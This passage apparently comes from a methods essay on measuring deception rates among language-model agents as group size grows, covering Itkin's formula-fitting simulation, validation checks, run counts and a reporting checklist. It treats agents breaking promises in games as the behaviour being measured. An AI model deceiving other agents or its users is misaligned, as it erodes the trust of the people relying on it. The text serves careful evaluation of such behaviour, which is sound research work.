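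Itkin collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a model, fits a formula with two to twelve parameters to them, and uses the formula to simulate every agent, so his method doesn't need a complete table. In one test, he collected 6,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model for $0.67 and used them to simulate a small economy of households that choose how much to work and spend.

How well the formula predicts large groups depends on what each agent can see. Itkin finds that if all agents react to the same population-wide figure, the error shrinks as 1/√N for N agents. If separate communities see different figures, part of the error remains however large N becomes. Even private differences in what agents see can leave a lasting error if agents respond to what they see in a strongly nonlinear way. The error for the spending decision should keep falling until about 25,000 agents, but the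 error for the work decision had already levelled off at 100.

Three of his checks would also apply to deception. The first is whether agents with no behaviour of their own produce the same result. Households that decided whether to work by coin toss reproduced one of the economy's well-known patterns, so that pattern was no evidence that the formula was right. A 50% rate of broken promises in a two-action game would fail this check too. The second is to predict a result not used to fit the formula, for example by fitting it to groups of 4 to 16 agents and predicting the rate at 32 before running them. The third is to use the deployed system's own prompts, because asking the model to reason first changed one of the economy's main correlations from −0.43 to −0.73. The work is a preprint by one researcher, it relies mainly on DeepSeek models, and none of its tests involved deception.

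Any low-compute method also needs a few direct runs at the largest size, but these can detect only large failures. With 32 agents and the assumptions used here, five runs give a 95% interval of about 27 percentage points on either side of the average. If one run in five ends in a completely different state, the chance of seeing no such run is 33% with five runs and about 4% with 14.

Research on simulated societies gives little reason to skip these checks. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews the field and finds that it has not adequately addressed validation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still calls validation methods "nascent", and reports that most studies that measure variation find less among simulated people than among real ones. This gap matters less here, because the test is meant to represent a system of language-model agents,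 not a human population. But a test with copies of one model and one prompt may vary less than a deployment with several models and many users, and its ρ may be wrong for that deployment.

Researchers compared the forum simulation's 30 runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from a real forum, using the same measures for both. An operator with logs from a small deployed system could check a simulation of that system in the same way before trusting a simulation of a larger one.

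### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about group size only if the report includes:

- every group size tested, and whether all the agents acted or the prompt merely mentioned them;
- the number of complete runs at each size, and the rule that determined when to stop adding them;
- the number of cases at each size and how often each kind occurred;
- the results for each language model at each size, as counts as well as percentages;
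- the spread of deception rates across runs, preferably as a plot of every run, with an estimate of ρ at each size;
- the equivalence margin, the date on which the researchers fixed it, and what they held constant as the group grew;
- the largest size to which the claim applies, with any extrapolation beyond it marked as such and the assumed shape of the trend stated.

As an example of the last item, Shi and colleagues limit their claims to three models, six games, five-agent groups and ten rounds, and ask readers not to cite their rates as estimates for deployed systems outside those conditions.
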